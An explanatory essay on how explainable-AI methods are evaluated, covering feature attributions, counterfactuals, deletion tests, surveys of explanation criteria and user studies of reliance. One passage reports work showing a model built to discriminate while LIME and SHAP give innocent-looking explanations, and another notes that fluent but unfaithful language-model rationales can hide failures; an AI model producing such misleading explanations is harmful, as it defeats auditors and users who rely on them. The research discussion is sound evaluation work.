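# Evaluating explainable AI in the settings where it is used

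## What an AI explanation is and how it can be tested

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine-learning research on how to show people why a model gave a particular output. Many widely used models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine their inputs in too many steps for anyone to follow. An explanation method produces an account of the output, usually after the fact and without changing the model. Some researchers instead build models simple enough to read directly, but nobody yet knows how to do that for large language models, so an after-the-fact account is often the only kind available for them.

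Not every system needs explaining. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the example of machines that sort mail by postal code. People accept the output because mistakes do little harm, or because long use has shown that the system works. The paper argues that explanations are needed when someone has a goal they cannot fully write down. A bank may want a fair lending model but be unable to list every way a model could be unfair. Looking at the reasons for individual decisions can help the bank notice what its tests left out.

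Researchers disagree about how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Most machine-learning researchers who check their explanations at all compute a score, without involving people. Others hold that an explanation is good only if it helps a particular person do a particular thing, and that it has to be tested by whether it does.

### One declined payment, four explanations

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an online merchant whose model gives each card payment a fraud score between 0 and 1000. The system approves most payments that score under 500 and declines those above 617. Fraud analysts review the ones in between, with the addresses, items, device and card history on their screens. Suppose the system declines a payment that scores 640. The cardholder, an analyst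 who handles the complaint and the engineer who maintains the model might all ask why.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. For a card payment, it might show that six attempts on the card within an hour added 150 points to the score and an unfamiliar device added 60. SHAP and LIME are the common methods. SHAP averages how much the score changes when an input joins different combinations of the other inputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the payment, scores them all, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For images, the same idea produces a heat map that colours the regions that most influenced the output. These numbers depend partly on the method used. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method rests on a choice about what it means for an input to be absent. They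 cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

An explanation by similar cases shows past payments that resemble the current one and how each turned out. For example, it might show that four of the five most similar payments were fraud. The reader has to work out what the cases have in common.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different decision. For example, if the payment had come from a familiar device, it would have scored 580 and an analyst would have looked at it. Designers want the change to be small, realistic and within the person's power, but these aims conflict. Stefanowski reports that even very similar methods produce markedly different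 counterfactuals.

The last form is a written rationale, a sentence or paragraph in ordinary language, such as "We declined this payment because rapid attempts from a new device often mean a stolen card." Language models write such text fluently. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three easily confused qualities of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did, plausibility is how sensible it seems to a reader, and utility is whether it helps the reader reach a goal. The stolen-card explanation is plausible regardless of what the model computed.

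### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests by how much of the real situation they keep. Most later work uses their terms.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing the real task. For example, fraud analysts would review real payments with and without explanations, and the merchant would count the money lost to wrong decisions. Success is strong evidence that the explanations help, because the test measures performance on the task the system is for. These studies are expensive, though, and experts have little time for them, so samples are small. Sarpong and Commey list low statistical power as their standard weakness. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the results with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task, which is a demanding baseline.

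Human-grounded evaluation asks people, often laypeople, to perform a simplified task. Researchers might ask them to pick the better of two explanations, to say what must change for a different output, or to guess what the model will output (forward simulation). Participants are plentiful and inexpensive to recruit, and the experimenter can vary one factor at a time, such as time pressure. The main weakness is that the simplified task differs from the real one. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people looked at photographs of animals, each with up to six heat maps or similar highlights, and chose up to two favourites. One method received 1,045 points, compared with 763 and 643 for its rivals. Participants clearly preferred that method, but they never had to use a highlight to catch a misidentified animal. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in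 which success at forward simulation did not predict success on an actual decision task.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants. A program computes a formal property of the explanations, such as faithfulness, brevity or stability (how similar the explanations are for similar inputs). It costs almost nothing, anyone can repeat it, and it can compare dozens of methods on thousands of cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended it mainly for kinds of explanation that earlier human experiments had validated, for methods too immature to try on people, and for settings where a human experiment would be unethical. The need for earlier validation is easy to forget, but a computed score is a proxy, and someone must have shown what it is a proxy for.

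### What a study with people has to compare

Even in a study with participants, a careless comparison can make an explanation seem responsible for an effect that came from something else. In one well-known study, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, and did better with a model's warnings and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that the doctors might have done just as well with the warnings and no explanations. The quantity of interest is the incremental effect, which is the difference between showing the same model output with an explanation and without one. Measuring it requires a group of participants who see only the output.

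Even then, an improvement might come merely from showing people something that looks like a reason. Researchers can test for this with a placebo explanation, which replaces the real one with random, irrelevant or empty content, such as "We declined this payment because its risk was too high." *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) traces the idea to psychological experiments by Langer and colleagues, who found that people will accept an uninformative excuse when the inconvenience is small. The later studies it summarises had mixed results. Eiband and colleagues found that placebo explanations raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did, whereas Nourani and colleagues found that users' confidence clearly differed depending on whether they saw meaningful or meaningless heat maps. Since the placebo effect varies by setting, a study has to measure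 it. Amarasinghe and colleagues did so by adding two groups, one given random explanations and the other irrelevant ones.

Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so a study needs to include both kinds of case and report them separately. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this for text written by language models in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High-school graduates judged machine answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and 25 people saw each style of explanation.

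The paper's abstract states that reasoning traces (the working a model generates before it answers) and one-sided justifications make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. The accuracy and recall figures in the same paper support a weaker claim. They imply that people who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones. With a one-sided justification the rates were 75% and 58%, and with a full reasoning trace they were 76% and 55%. Most of the increase in acceptance was therefore for right answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by two to five percentage points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, about 47%, but that difference could also be due to chance.

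### The deletion test, worked by hand

Faithfulness is the property that researchers compute most often, and the deletion test is a standard way to do it. Researchers remove the inputs one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and score the case again after each removal. If the highest-ranked inputs are the ones that affect the model's score, the score should drop fast, and faster than it would if the inputs were removed in a random order.

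Suppose a fraud model starts every payment at 300 points and adds a fixed number of points per unit of each input. The declined payment scores 640.

| Input | This payment | Points per unit | Fall if set to zero | Ordinary payment | Fall if set to the ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the card in the past hour | 6 | 25 | 150 | 1 | 125 |
| Shipping distance (hundreds of km) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 8 | 20 |
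| New device (1 = yes) | 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Order value (hundreds of dollars) | 3 | 10 | 30 | 2 | 10 |

An explanation ranks the inputs by importance as attempts, distance, device and value. Setting them to zero in that order lowers the score from 640 to 490, 390, 330 and then 300. Researchers summarise the curve of these scores by the area under it, which here is its average height, 420. A random order would average 470 and the reverse order 520. Lower is better, so the explanation passes.

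But a model of this kind needs a value for every input, so a tester who "removes" an input has to replace it with something, such as zero or the value from an ordinary payment. This merchant ships all over the country, so long distances are common, and an explanation that compares the payment with an ordinary one would rank the new device above the distance. For the same model and payment, this second explanation loses to the first when tested with zeros, averaging 430, but wins when tested with ordinary values, averaging 484 against 494.

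Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that this is a general problem. They prove that for linear models like the invented one, one group of attribution methods is optimal when the gaps are filled with zeros, and another when random noise is added. They also ran more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with a standard image classifier, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement used. Practice still varies. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), for example, uses random draws from a normal distribution.

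Some replacements also create impossible cases, such as a card payment with no attempts and no value. Sarpong and Commey note that such inputs were absent from the model's training data, so the score may fall because the case is unusual rather than because the input is important. Retraining the model after each round of deletions largely removes this objection, but it requires a full training run for every point on the curve. Picard and colleagues looked for an existing replacement that erases information and still leaves a natural-looking image, and found none that did both well.

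Even a perfect result on this test would not show whether the analyst or the cardholder reads the list correctly, decides faster, or notices when the model is wrong. The analyst can already see six attempts in an hour on the screen, so the top line of the explanation may add nothing. The cardholder may not know what counts as a new device.

### The argument for testing in context

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) draw on social science in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* to turn this complaint into roughly the following argument.

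1. An explanation is an attempt to fill a gap in someone's understanding.
2. The gap lies between what the person understands now and what they need to understand for their purpose.
3. An explanation is good to the extent that it fills the gap.
4. Therefore the quality of an explanation depends on the purpose, and on the person.

The cardholder wants the payment to go through, and a counterfactual may be all they need. The engineer wants to know whether the model penalises honest customers who have just bought a phone, and for that a single counterfactual is nearly useless. If the argument is right, no explanation method is simply better than another, and anyone who proposes one should say what it is for. (Which qualities matter for which purpose is a further, empirical matter.)

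The third premise is the most open to attack, because something false can also fill a gap in understanding. Someone who reads a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may feel that they understand, act with confidence and be wrong about the model. Sun warns that such explanations can hide the failures users ought to catch. Sarpong and Commey describe an extreme case, in which Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be built to discriminate on real data while LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations for it. Participants in a user study would have little chance of noticing. On this view, technical checks must come first, and some of them are both quick and decisive. If replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers barely changes the heat map, the heat map does not reflect what the network had learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular technique, failed this check.

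This is a good reason to run technical checks before recruiting anyone, but a much weaker reason to run only those checks. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithfulness as usually necessary and rarely sufficient, because a counterfactual can be perfectly true to the model and still depend on a change the applicant can't make, such as being younger. They allow that faithfulness may not even be necessary when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an answer. There is also no single technical check to put first. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one faithfulness measure ranked highest often came last on another. The tester therefore has to choose a measure, which seems hard to do without asking what the explanation is for.

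The other serious objection is that user studies are expensive and their findings are hard to combine. A study of fraud analysts at one merchant takes months, and it may reveal nothing about radiologists, or even about another merchant. Deletion scores can at least be compared across hundreds of papers. Liao and colleagues themselves complain that researchers who do study users choose their designs and measures too inconsistently to build general knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim had foreseen this difficulty and imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use the table to learn which tasks resemble each other and to predict the empty cells. Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that filling it would be expensive, since each cell needs a study in a real application.

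As a compromise, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers check with people that a computed score predicts success on a given task, and then use the score freely for that task. This seems the most promising answer to the cost objection, but it depends on such scores existing. They doubt that standards will emerge simply because enough methods are available. Standards did emerge that way in deep learning, where working systems came before theory, but they argue that deep learning had prediction accuracy as a clear measure of progress and explanation research has nothing comparable.

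### How often researchers test with people

Two recent counts of how many explainable AI papers report evaluations with people give very different figures. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of scholarly papers. They found 18,254 English-language papers, excluding reviews, whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a close variant. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase suggesting human testing. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had run some kind of evaluation with people.

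Moshkovitz and colleagues identified 617 recent papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. About 11% claimed a user study, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 77% proposed a new method. To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it 88% of the time. Because that small sample was spread over 20 different questions, it gives little evidence that the user-study figure is accurate, although the figure stayed between 9% and 11% across all six conference editions.

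Much of the gap between 0.7% and 11% probably comes from how Suh and colleagues searched. They looked only at titles and abstracts, and only for "human" or "user" directly followed by a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Their list did not include "study", so they would have counted a paper as having no human test if its abstract mentioned a "user study", the most common name for such a test, but used none of the listed phrases. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about user studies by name, regardless of the abstract's wording.

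The denominators also differ. The 18,254 papers come from every field that uses the label and include scientific work that uses explanations to make discoveries and isn't meant for lay users. The 617 come from selective conferences. The 0.7% figure is therefore best read as a lower bound. Suh and colleagues rightly argue that even a tenfold error would leave only 7%, but an error that large looks quite possible. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from top conferences, in which one in five had evaluated with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues found rates of 19% to 20% at two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language. A reasonable estimate for the main venues is that between a tenth and a fifth of papers evaluate with users.

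Those figures include studies of any quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, many recruited students instead of the intended users, and many asked little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable. The share of papers with an application-grounded test must be even lower, but neither count measures it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used after-the-fact explanation methods. Most (24) used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques within it. Eighteen respondents chose methods for their ease of use or good documentation, and 10 for their rigorous research backing. Only 4 had evaluated their explanations with a user study, 12 had used a quantitative measure, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26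 said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. Also, few respondents had run a test that could have shown them they were mistaken.

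## A survey of which qualities matter for which purpose

If a good explanation is one that serves its purpose, designers need to know which qualities matter for each purpose. Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers about this. Participants read about an imaginary AI system and rated how important each of twelve qualities would be for up to six purposes. They did not perform any tasks using explanations, so the results are opinions about what would help, though they can still suggest what to test first.

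### Six purposes

Liao and colleagues define a usage context by the purpose for which someone wants an explanation. They took most of their six contexts from *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), a study based on interviews with 20 design practitioners about 16 AI products.

| Usage context | What the person wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | To find and fix the model's faults | An engineer investigates why a fraud model declines honest customers |
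| Capability assessment | To learn what a system does well and badly, and so whether and how to use it | An investor asks which risks a new investment assistant tends to underestimate |
| Decision support | To decide what to do about one output | A supply-chain planner asks why the system expects a delivery to be late |
| Adapting control | To change data, settings or habits so that the system works better | A clinician learns how software reads clinic notes, and writes them differently |
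| Domain learning | To learn about the subject itself | An investor studies a model's explanations to learn what makes an investment risky |
| Model auditing | To check that the model meets legal or ethical standards | A compliance officer checks a lending model for discrimination |

The examples of the planner and the clinician come from interviews by Liao, Gruen and Miller. A designer of the supply-chain tool told them that planners can do nothing about a delay caused by the weather, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem. Planners want to know the reason for a delay because it determines what they do next.

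One person in the same job can have several of these purposes and need different explanations for them. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-prediction system while learning to use it, and later wants the reasons for one patient's score.

Liao and colleagues focused on people's immediate dealings with a system and left out later steps such as contesting a decision, so the cardholder whose payment was declined fits none of the six contexts.

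### Twelve criteria

To compile their list of qualities, Liao and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2020 and relied mainly on two earlier lists. The table paraphrases the definitions that participants saw and adds the researchers' comments on measurement.

| Criterion | A good explanation... | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | is true to how the model produced its output | Several computed scores |
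| Completeness | covers everything the model uses, or helps people understand many outputs | Coverage of different groups in the data |
| Stability | stays consistent for similar cases | Several computed scores |
| Compactness | gives only what is necessary | A count of units of information, though people may have to judge what is necessary |
| Uncertainty communication | reflects how confident the model is | No established measure in 2022 |
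| Interactivity | can answer follow-up questions | Depends on the kinds of question allowed |
| Translucence | is open about its own limits, such as when it holds | Comparison with the true limits |
| Comprehensibility | is easy to understand | Accuracy and speed of understanding |
| Actionability | helps the person decide what to do next | Success at the person's own task |
| Coherence | fits what the person already knows about the subject | People's own reports |
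| Novelty | tells the person something new or surprising | People's own reports |
| Personalisation | suits the person's needs and preferences, such as level of detail | People's own reports |

The reason for asking about priorities is that a designer can't maximise all twelve qualities at once. Completeness conflicts with compactness, because covering everything the model uses makes an explanation longer. Faithfulness can conflict with stability, because if the model treats two nearly identical payments differently, faithful explanations of them have to differ too. Faithfulness can also conflict with coherence when the model relies on something an expert considers irrelevant.

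### How the survey worked

The researchers wrote descriptions of five AI applications: a personal investment assistant, and systems for assessing loan applications, selecting job candidates, diagnosing common illnesses and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They chose applications that were technically feasible, familiar and high-stakes. Each expert saw one application, picked at random, and rated every criterion from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for each context. Two experts who had no experience developing models skipped the model improvement context.

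Liao and colleagues recruited experts by contacting 25 researchers who had published substantially on explainable AI and asking them to pass the survey on. Of the 35 people who took part, 22 described themselves as very knowledgeable about the field. But they were imagining what a loan officer or a judge would need, and 18 were only somewhat or slightly confident about the application they had been given.

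The second survey recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who reported owning financial assets. They all rated the investment assistant, and they skipped model improvement because few had relevant experience. Since most knew little about explainable AI, they first practised on film recommendations, choosing which of two explanations better showed each criterion. They had to get at least half of the twelve choices right. The researchers excluded five people who finished in under ten minutes, which left 32.

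### What participants considered important

Faithfulness had the highest overall average in both groups, 4.30 among experts and 4.38 among crowd workers. But translucence averaged 4.25 among experts, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). The next table gives the two groups' combined average ratings for six of the criteria.

| Usage context | Faithfulness | Translucence | Uncertainty | Stability | Comprehensibility | Completeness |
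|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement (experts only) | 4.61 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 4.27 | 3.94 | 3.67 |
| Capability assessment | 4.10 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 3.45 |
| Decision support | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.31 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
| Adapting control | 4.31 | 4.36* | 4.34 | 4.09 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Domain learning | 4.24 | 4.16* | 4.03* | 4.27 | 4.19 | 4.04* |
| Model auditing | 4.66 | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.97 | 3.60 | 4.28 |

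(An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the two groups' separate averages, because the paper's combined figure does not match them.)

Of these six criteria, completeness varies most with purpose, averaging 4.28 for auditing and 3.34 for decision support. An auditor who sees only part of what a model uses may miss the illegal part, while someone acting on a single recommendation can usually do without a complete explanation. Comprehensibility is rated higher for decision support (4.07) than for auditing (3.60). Faithfulness ranks first for model improvement and auditing but only fourth for capability assessment, where one participant thought that leaving out some details might help newcomers.

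Participants rated uncertainty and translucence highly for every purpose, but Liao and colleagues point out that few existing methods provide either. A typical feature attribution might show that six attempts on a card added 150 points to its fraud score, but not how often the model is wrong about such payments, or whether the 150 points depend on an arbitrary choice of comparison.

The purpose changed which criteria the experts put first (p = 0.038). The application had no significant effect on the ratings in general or on the order of the criteria. The effect of purpose did not differ significantly between experts and crowd workers (p = 0.529).

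The two groups differed in their overall priorities (p = 0.002). Crowd workers gave personalisation 3.88 on average, while experts gave it 3.14. For decision support, experts put interactivity first with 4.29, while crowd workers gave it 3.81. Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that offers the right explanation without being asked. This is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the application, because all the crowd workers were judging an investment assistant and only about a fifth of the experts were.

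### From ratings to a choice of method

Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. A researcher would score an explanation method on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's importance rating for a given context, and add the results. A low total would be a warning against using the method in that context.

Suppose Explainer A produces long, thorough explanations and scores 0.9 on completeness and 0.4 on comprehensibility. Explainer B produces short, plain ones and scores 0.4 on completeness and 0.9 on comprehensibility. The totals for these two criteria alone are as follows.

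| Usage context | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model auditing | 0.9 × 4.28 + 0.4 × 3.60 = **5.29** | 0.4 × 4.28 + 0.9 × 3.60 = 4.95 |
| Decision support | 0.9 × 3.34 + 0.4 × 4.07 = 4.63 | 0.4 × 3.34 + 0.9 × 4.07 = **5.00** |

A wins for auditing and B for decision support, as one would expect from the argument for testing in context. But the winner changes only because the two explainers are evenly matched. A leads by 0.5 on completeness, and B leads by 0.5 on comprehensibility. If A scored 0.5 on comprehensibility instead of 0.4, it would win in both contexts, and if it scored 0.3, B would win in both. The winner changes only if B's lead on comprehensibility is between 0.82 and 1.19 times A's lead on completeness. These limits are the ratios of the weights, 3.34/4.07 and 4.28/3.60.

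If two methods had independent random scores on all twelve criteria, switching from the auditing weights to the decision-support weights would still change which method ranked higher in only about 4% of cases. Real methods often gain on one criterion by giving up another, which would make reversals more common. But the weights are too similar for purpose to matter much in this calculation. Either purpose matters less than claimed, or a weighted sum of average ratings represents its effect poorly.

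The second explanation seems more likely, because a sum lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. A method with no faithfulness and perfect scores on everything else would get 89% of the maximum for auditing, even though an auditor could learn nothing reliable about the model from it. Auditors need a minimum level of faithfulness, however clear the explanation is.

The sum also requires twelve scores on a common scale, and several of the criteria can only be measured by asking people, so user studies are still needed. Liao and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers. They also suggest a simpler use of the ratings, concentrating on the top few criteria for a purpose when a full study is too expensive. This is the better use, preferably with a minimum score for each of those criteria.

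### How much the opinions can establish

People can be wrong about what helps them. Liao and Varshney describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants predicted apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how the model weighted each feature were worse at detecting its mistakes. Most people would probably have expected the opposite and said so in a survey.

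For uncertainty, the behavioural evidence agrees better with the ratings. Liao and Varshney report that studies have repeatedly found that showing a model's uncertainty about a prediction improves appropriate reliance more than explaining the prediction does. This fits the ratings for decision support, where participants ranked uncertainty first. But a confidence figure next to the output would be enough to show uncertainty, so participants may have been asking for more information about the system, and not necessarily for a better explanation.

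The criteria can also be tested, rather than relying on opinions. *Maxplain* (Deb, 2023), a master's thesis that builds on the survey, tests four of them using questions with right answers. Crowd workers took the part of judges or loan officers and answered from screenshots of two explanation tools, a dashboard of charts and a system that answers questions in conversation. For uncertainty, they said which of two defendants the model was more confident about. For translucence, they judged whether a particular prediction was likely to be wrong.

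Right answers show that people can find and understand the information, which ratings of importance can't. But right answers don't show that a loan officer with the same information would make better loans. Screenshots are also a weak test of a conversational tool, because people can't ask them their own questions, which is the tool's main attraction.

The finding that application made no difference is much weaker than the finding that purpose did. Each expert rated several purposes but only one application, so comparisons between applications depended on groups of about seven people. If experts' ratings of a criterion have a standard deviation of about one point, a comparison of two groups of seven has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.6 points or more. The experts' average rating for completeness was 4.37 for auditing and 3.11 for decision support, a difference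 of 1.26 points. The survey could easily have missed an effect of application that large.

All five applications concerned serious decisions about a person's money, health, work or liberty, so even a much larger survey of them could not show that the same priorities hold for film recommendations or factory inspection.

Participants rated the same twelve criteria for one purpose after another, which may have encouraged them to look for differences between purposes. Still, most of the differences have sensible reasons, which several participants gave in their comments. The survey is reasonable evidence that experts think priorities depend on purpose, but experiments are needed to measure how much the benefits of an explanation depend on it.

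### What people know and what they want

The comments also suggest that participants considered the user's knowledge as well as the purpose. One expert rated interactivity lower for model improvement because they assumed that an expert would be doing the work and could "get to the bottom of some model behavior" unaided. A doctor with no training in machine learning who was helping to correct a diagnostic model would have the same purpose, but being able to ask questions might matter a great deal to them.

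In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should describe users' knowledge and objectives separately, because the usual categories mix them up. Some frameworks divide users into novices and experts and assume that novices want teaching while experts want to debug the model. Others divide them by role, which may put a doctor and a patient together as "consumers" of a diagnosis. The doctor chooses what treatment to offer and the patient chooses whether to accept it, but their medical knowledge is very different.

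Suresh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is theory that people learn through study, instrumental knowledge is the ability to use tools and methods, and personal knowledge comes from experience and culture. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. A loan applicant with no knowledge of statistics may know from experience that banks have long avoided lending in her neighbourhood, and so might recognise a suspicious pattern that the model's developer would miss.

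They describe what people want at three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including improving a model, deciding how to act on its output, learning about a subject and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether a particular prediction is reliable. A single task can serve several objectives. For example, detecting discrimination can help an applicant contest a refusal and help a loan officer decide whether to follow the model's advice.

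The six contexts in the survey correspond roughly to the middle level of this framework. Liao and colleagues cite it and acknowledge that users' characteristics could change the priorities further, but their surveys did not vary knowledge and purpose independently, for instance by describing one auditor with a technical background and one without. Experiments on skin diagnosis have since compared lay people with doctors directly.

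To check the framework, Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers on interpretable machine learning and found that it could consistently describe the users and needs in them. They found many references to formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning, but only two papers mentioned personal knowledge. The exercise shows that the categories are broad enough to describe existing research, but not that they help designers choose better explanations.

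### What the Dagstuhl seminar added

In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer-science conference centre in Germany, to develop experiment designs that others could reuse. They started from the survey's criteria and found them too technical. Stumpf, Teso and Daly write in *Explainability in Focus* that the list omits, among other things, reliance, cognitive load (the mental effort an explanation demands) and how well the person and the system perform together.

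The criticism is partly unfair, because Liao and colleagues deliberately listed qualities of explanations and left out the results of using them, such as reliance, joint performance and better decisions. Cognitive load is less clear-cut, because compactness and comprehensibility already cover some of it. But the criticism is a good reason not to treat a high score on the twelve criteria as success, since an explanation could do well on most of them and still lead a fraud analyst to approve more payments on stolen cards.

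The seminar's definitions separate several qualities that user studies often confuse. Perceived understanding is how well people think they understand a model, and actual understanding is how accurate they are when tested. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both, because someone who is confident but mistaken may use the system too much. They also separate trust, which people can report in a questionnaire, from reliance, which researchers can observe. One measure of reliance is the switch rate. Participants give their own answer before seeing the model's, and the switch rate is how often they change to the model's answer when the two disagree. Recording whether the model was right also lets researchers distinguish appropriate reliance from over-reliance.

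The seminar participants then discussed which measures matter for some of the purposes. For auditing, they chose actual understanding, faithfulness, stability and coverage of as many cases as possible, which is close to completeness. These choices largely agree with the survey, although both rest on specialists' judgement. The participants also included the auditor's self-reported trust in the system, which is an odd measure of success because an explanation that helps an auditor discover discrimination ought to reduce her trust.

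For model improvement, they included the corrected model's performance among the main measures. They also specified that experimenters should measure how much the explanations change that performance, which ratings of the explanations themselves cannot measure.

The twelve criteria are not exhaustive. At the same seminar, Timo Speith presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, which together had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. Many of these overlapped or were the same property under another name. A longer list would make it harder to choose measures. The seminar's more useful contribution was to introduce outcomes that researchers could use to check their existing criteria.

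### Time, stakes and workflow

People with the same purpose and knowledge can still need different explanations because their working conditions differ. A fraud analyst and a loan committee, for example, both use explanations for decision support. The analyst has hundreds of payments to review and may need something she can read in seconds, while the committee has an afternoon to consider one large loan and can work through a long account and ask for more.

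Participants in the survey took time into account even though it was not one of the variables. One suggested that comprehensibility could be lower for adapting control because "the user has time to stop and think for a while". Another valued comprehensibility for decision support because explanations had to fit into a work routine without making it less efficient. The difference between the ratings for these two contexts may therefore partly reflect participants' guesses about how much time users have. Those guesses matter because people with little time or attention to spare were less able to use explanations in studies cited by Liao and Varshney.

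The practitioners in *Questioning the AI* mentioned several such conditions when they said which questions users would ask. These included how serious the outcome was, how urgent and complex the decision was, and whether the user was new to the system or had just seen a strange result. The survey can't show the effect of stakes, because all of its applications were high-stakes by design. When mistakes do little harm, people might reasonably prefer a short explanation to a complete one, or no explanation at all.

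Fit with workflow is harder to express as a quality of the explanation, and none of the twelve criteria quite covers it. A designer of a medical imaging system told Liao, Gruen and Miller that giving doctors more explanation made integration less smooth, and that "not breaking their workflow is the most important factor to their happiness". Doctors may ignore even a faithful, clear and useful explanation if they have to open another window for every patient.

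The order in which people see information can also matter. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a rail company that uses an AI system to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. The company has to fill many posts quickly, so its recruiters may look mainly at the applicants near the top. The ranking could then affect who gets an interview, however good the explanations are. An experiment that showed recruiters one application at a time would miss this effect.

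Holmes and colleagues recommend that organisations write down the workflow, constraints and incentives before they choose what to measure. Policies and job descriptions can supply some of this information. To learn about time pressure and informal workarounds, they argue, evaluators usually have to talk to the people who do the work.

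## Studies of meals and pension timing, where easy measures misled

Application-grounded studies are expensive, so researchers often ask participants to predict the model's output, or to rate their trust in the model or their satisfaction with its explanations. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the results of both methods with the decisions people made with a model's help in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

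### Judging the fat on a plate

Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each. An AI answered the same question. It was simulated, so the researchers could choose when it made mistakes, and they had it answer incorrectly for a quarter of the plates.

The AI's answers came with two kinds of explanation. An example-based explanation showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, and participants had to draw their own conclusions. A rule-based explanation, which was loosely named, listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants saw no rule and had to know for themselves that bacon is fatty. Both kinds could reveal the AI's mistakes. One ingredient list included avocado and bacon when the plate held apples and beets. In another case, the similar plates showed that the AI had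 mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

In the first experiment, 183 online workers did a proxy task. The researchers told them the actual fat content of each plate and asked what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 workers made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who got explanations saw examples for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the other half.

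| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredient lists | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers overall | 64% | 64% | 74%* | 73%* |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

(An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the separate results for the AI's right and wrong recommendations.)

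People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the version with examples, while people who made the decisions themselves trusted and preferred the version with ingredient lists. The differences in trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up.

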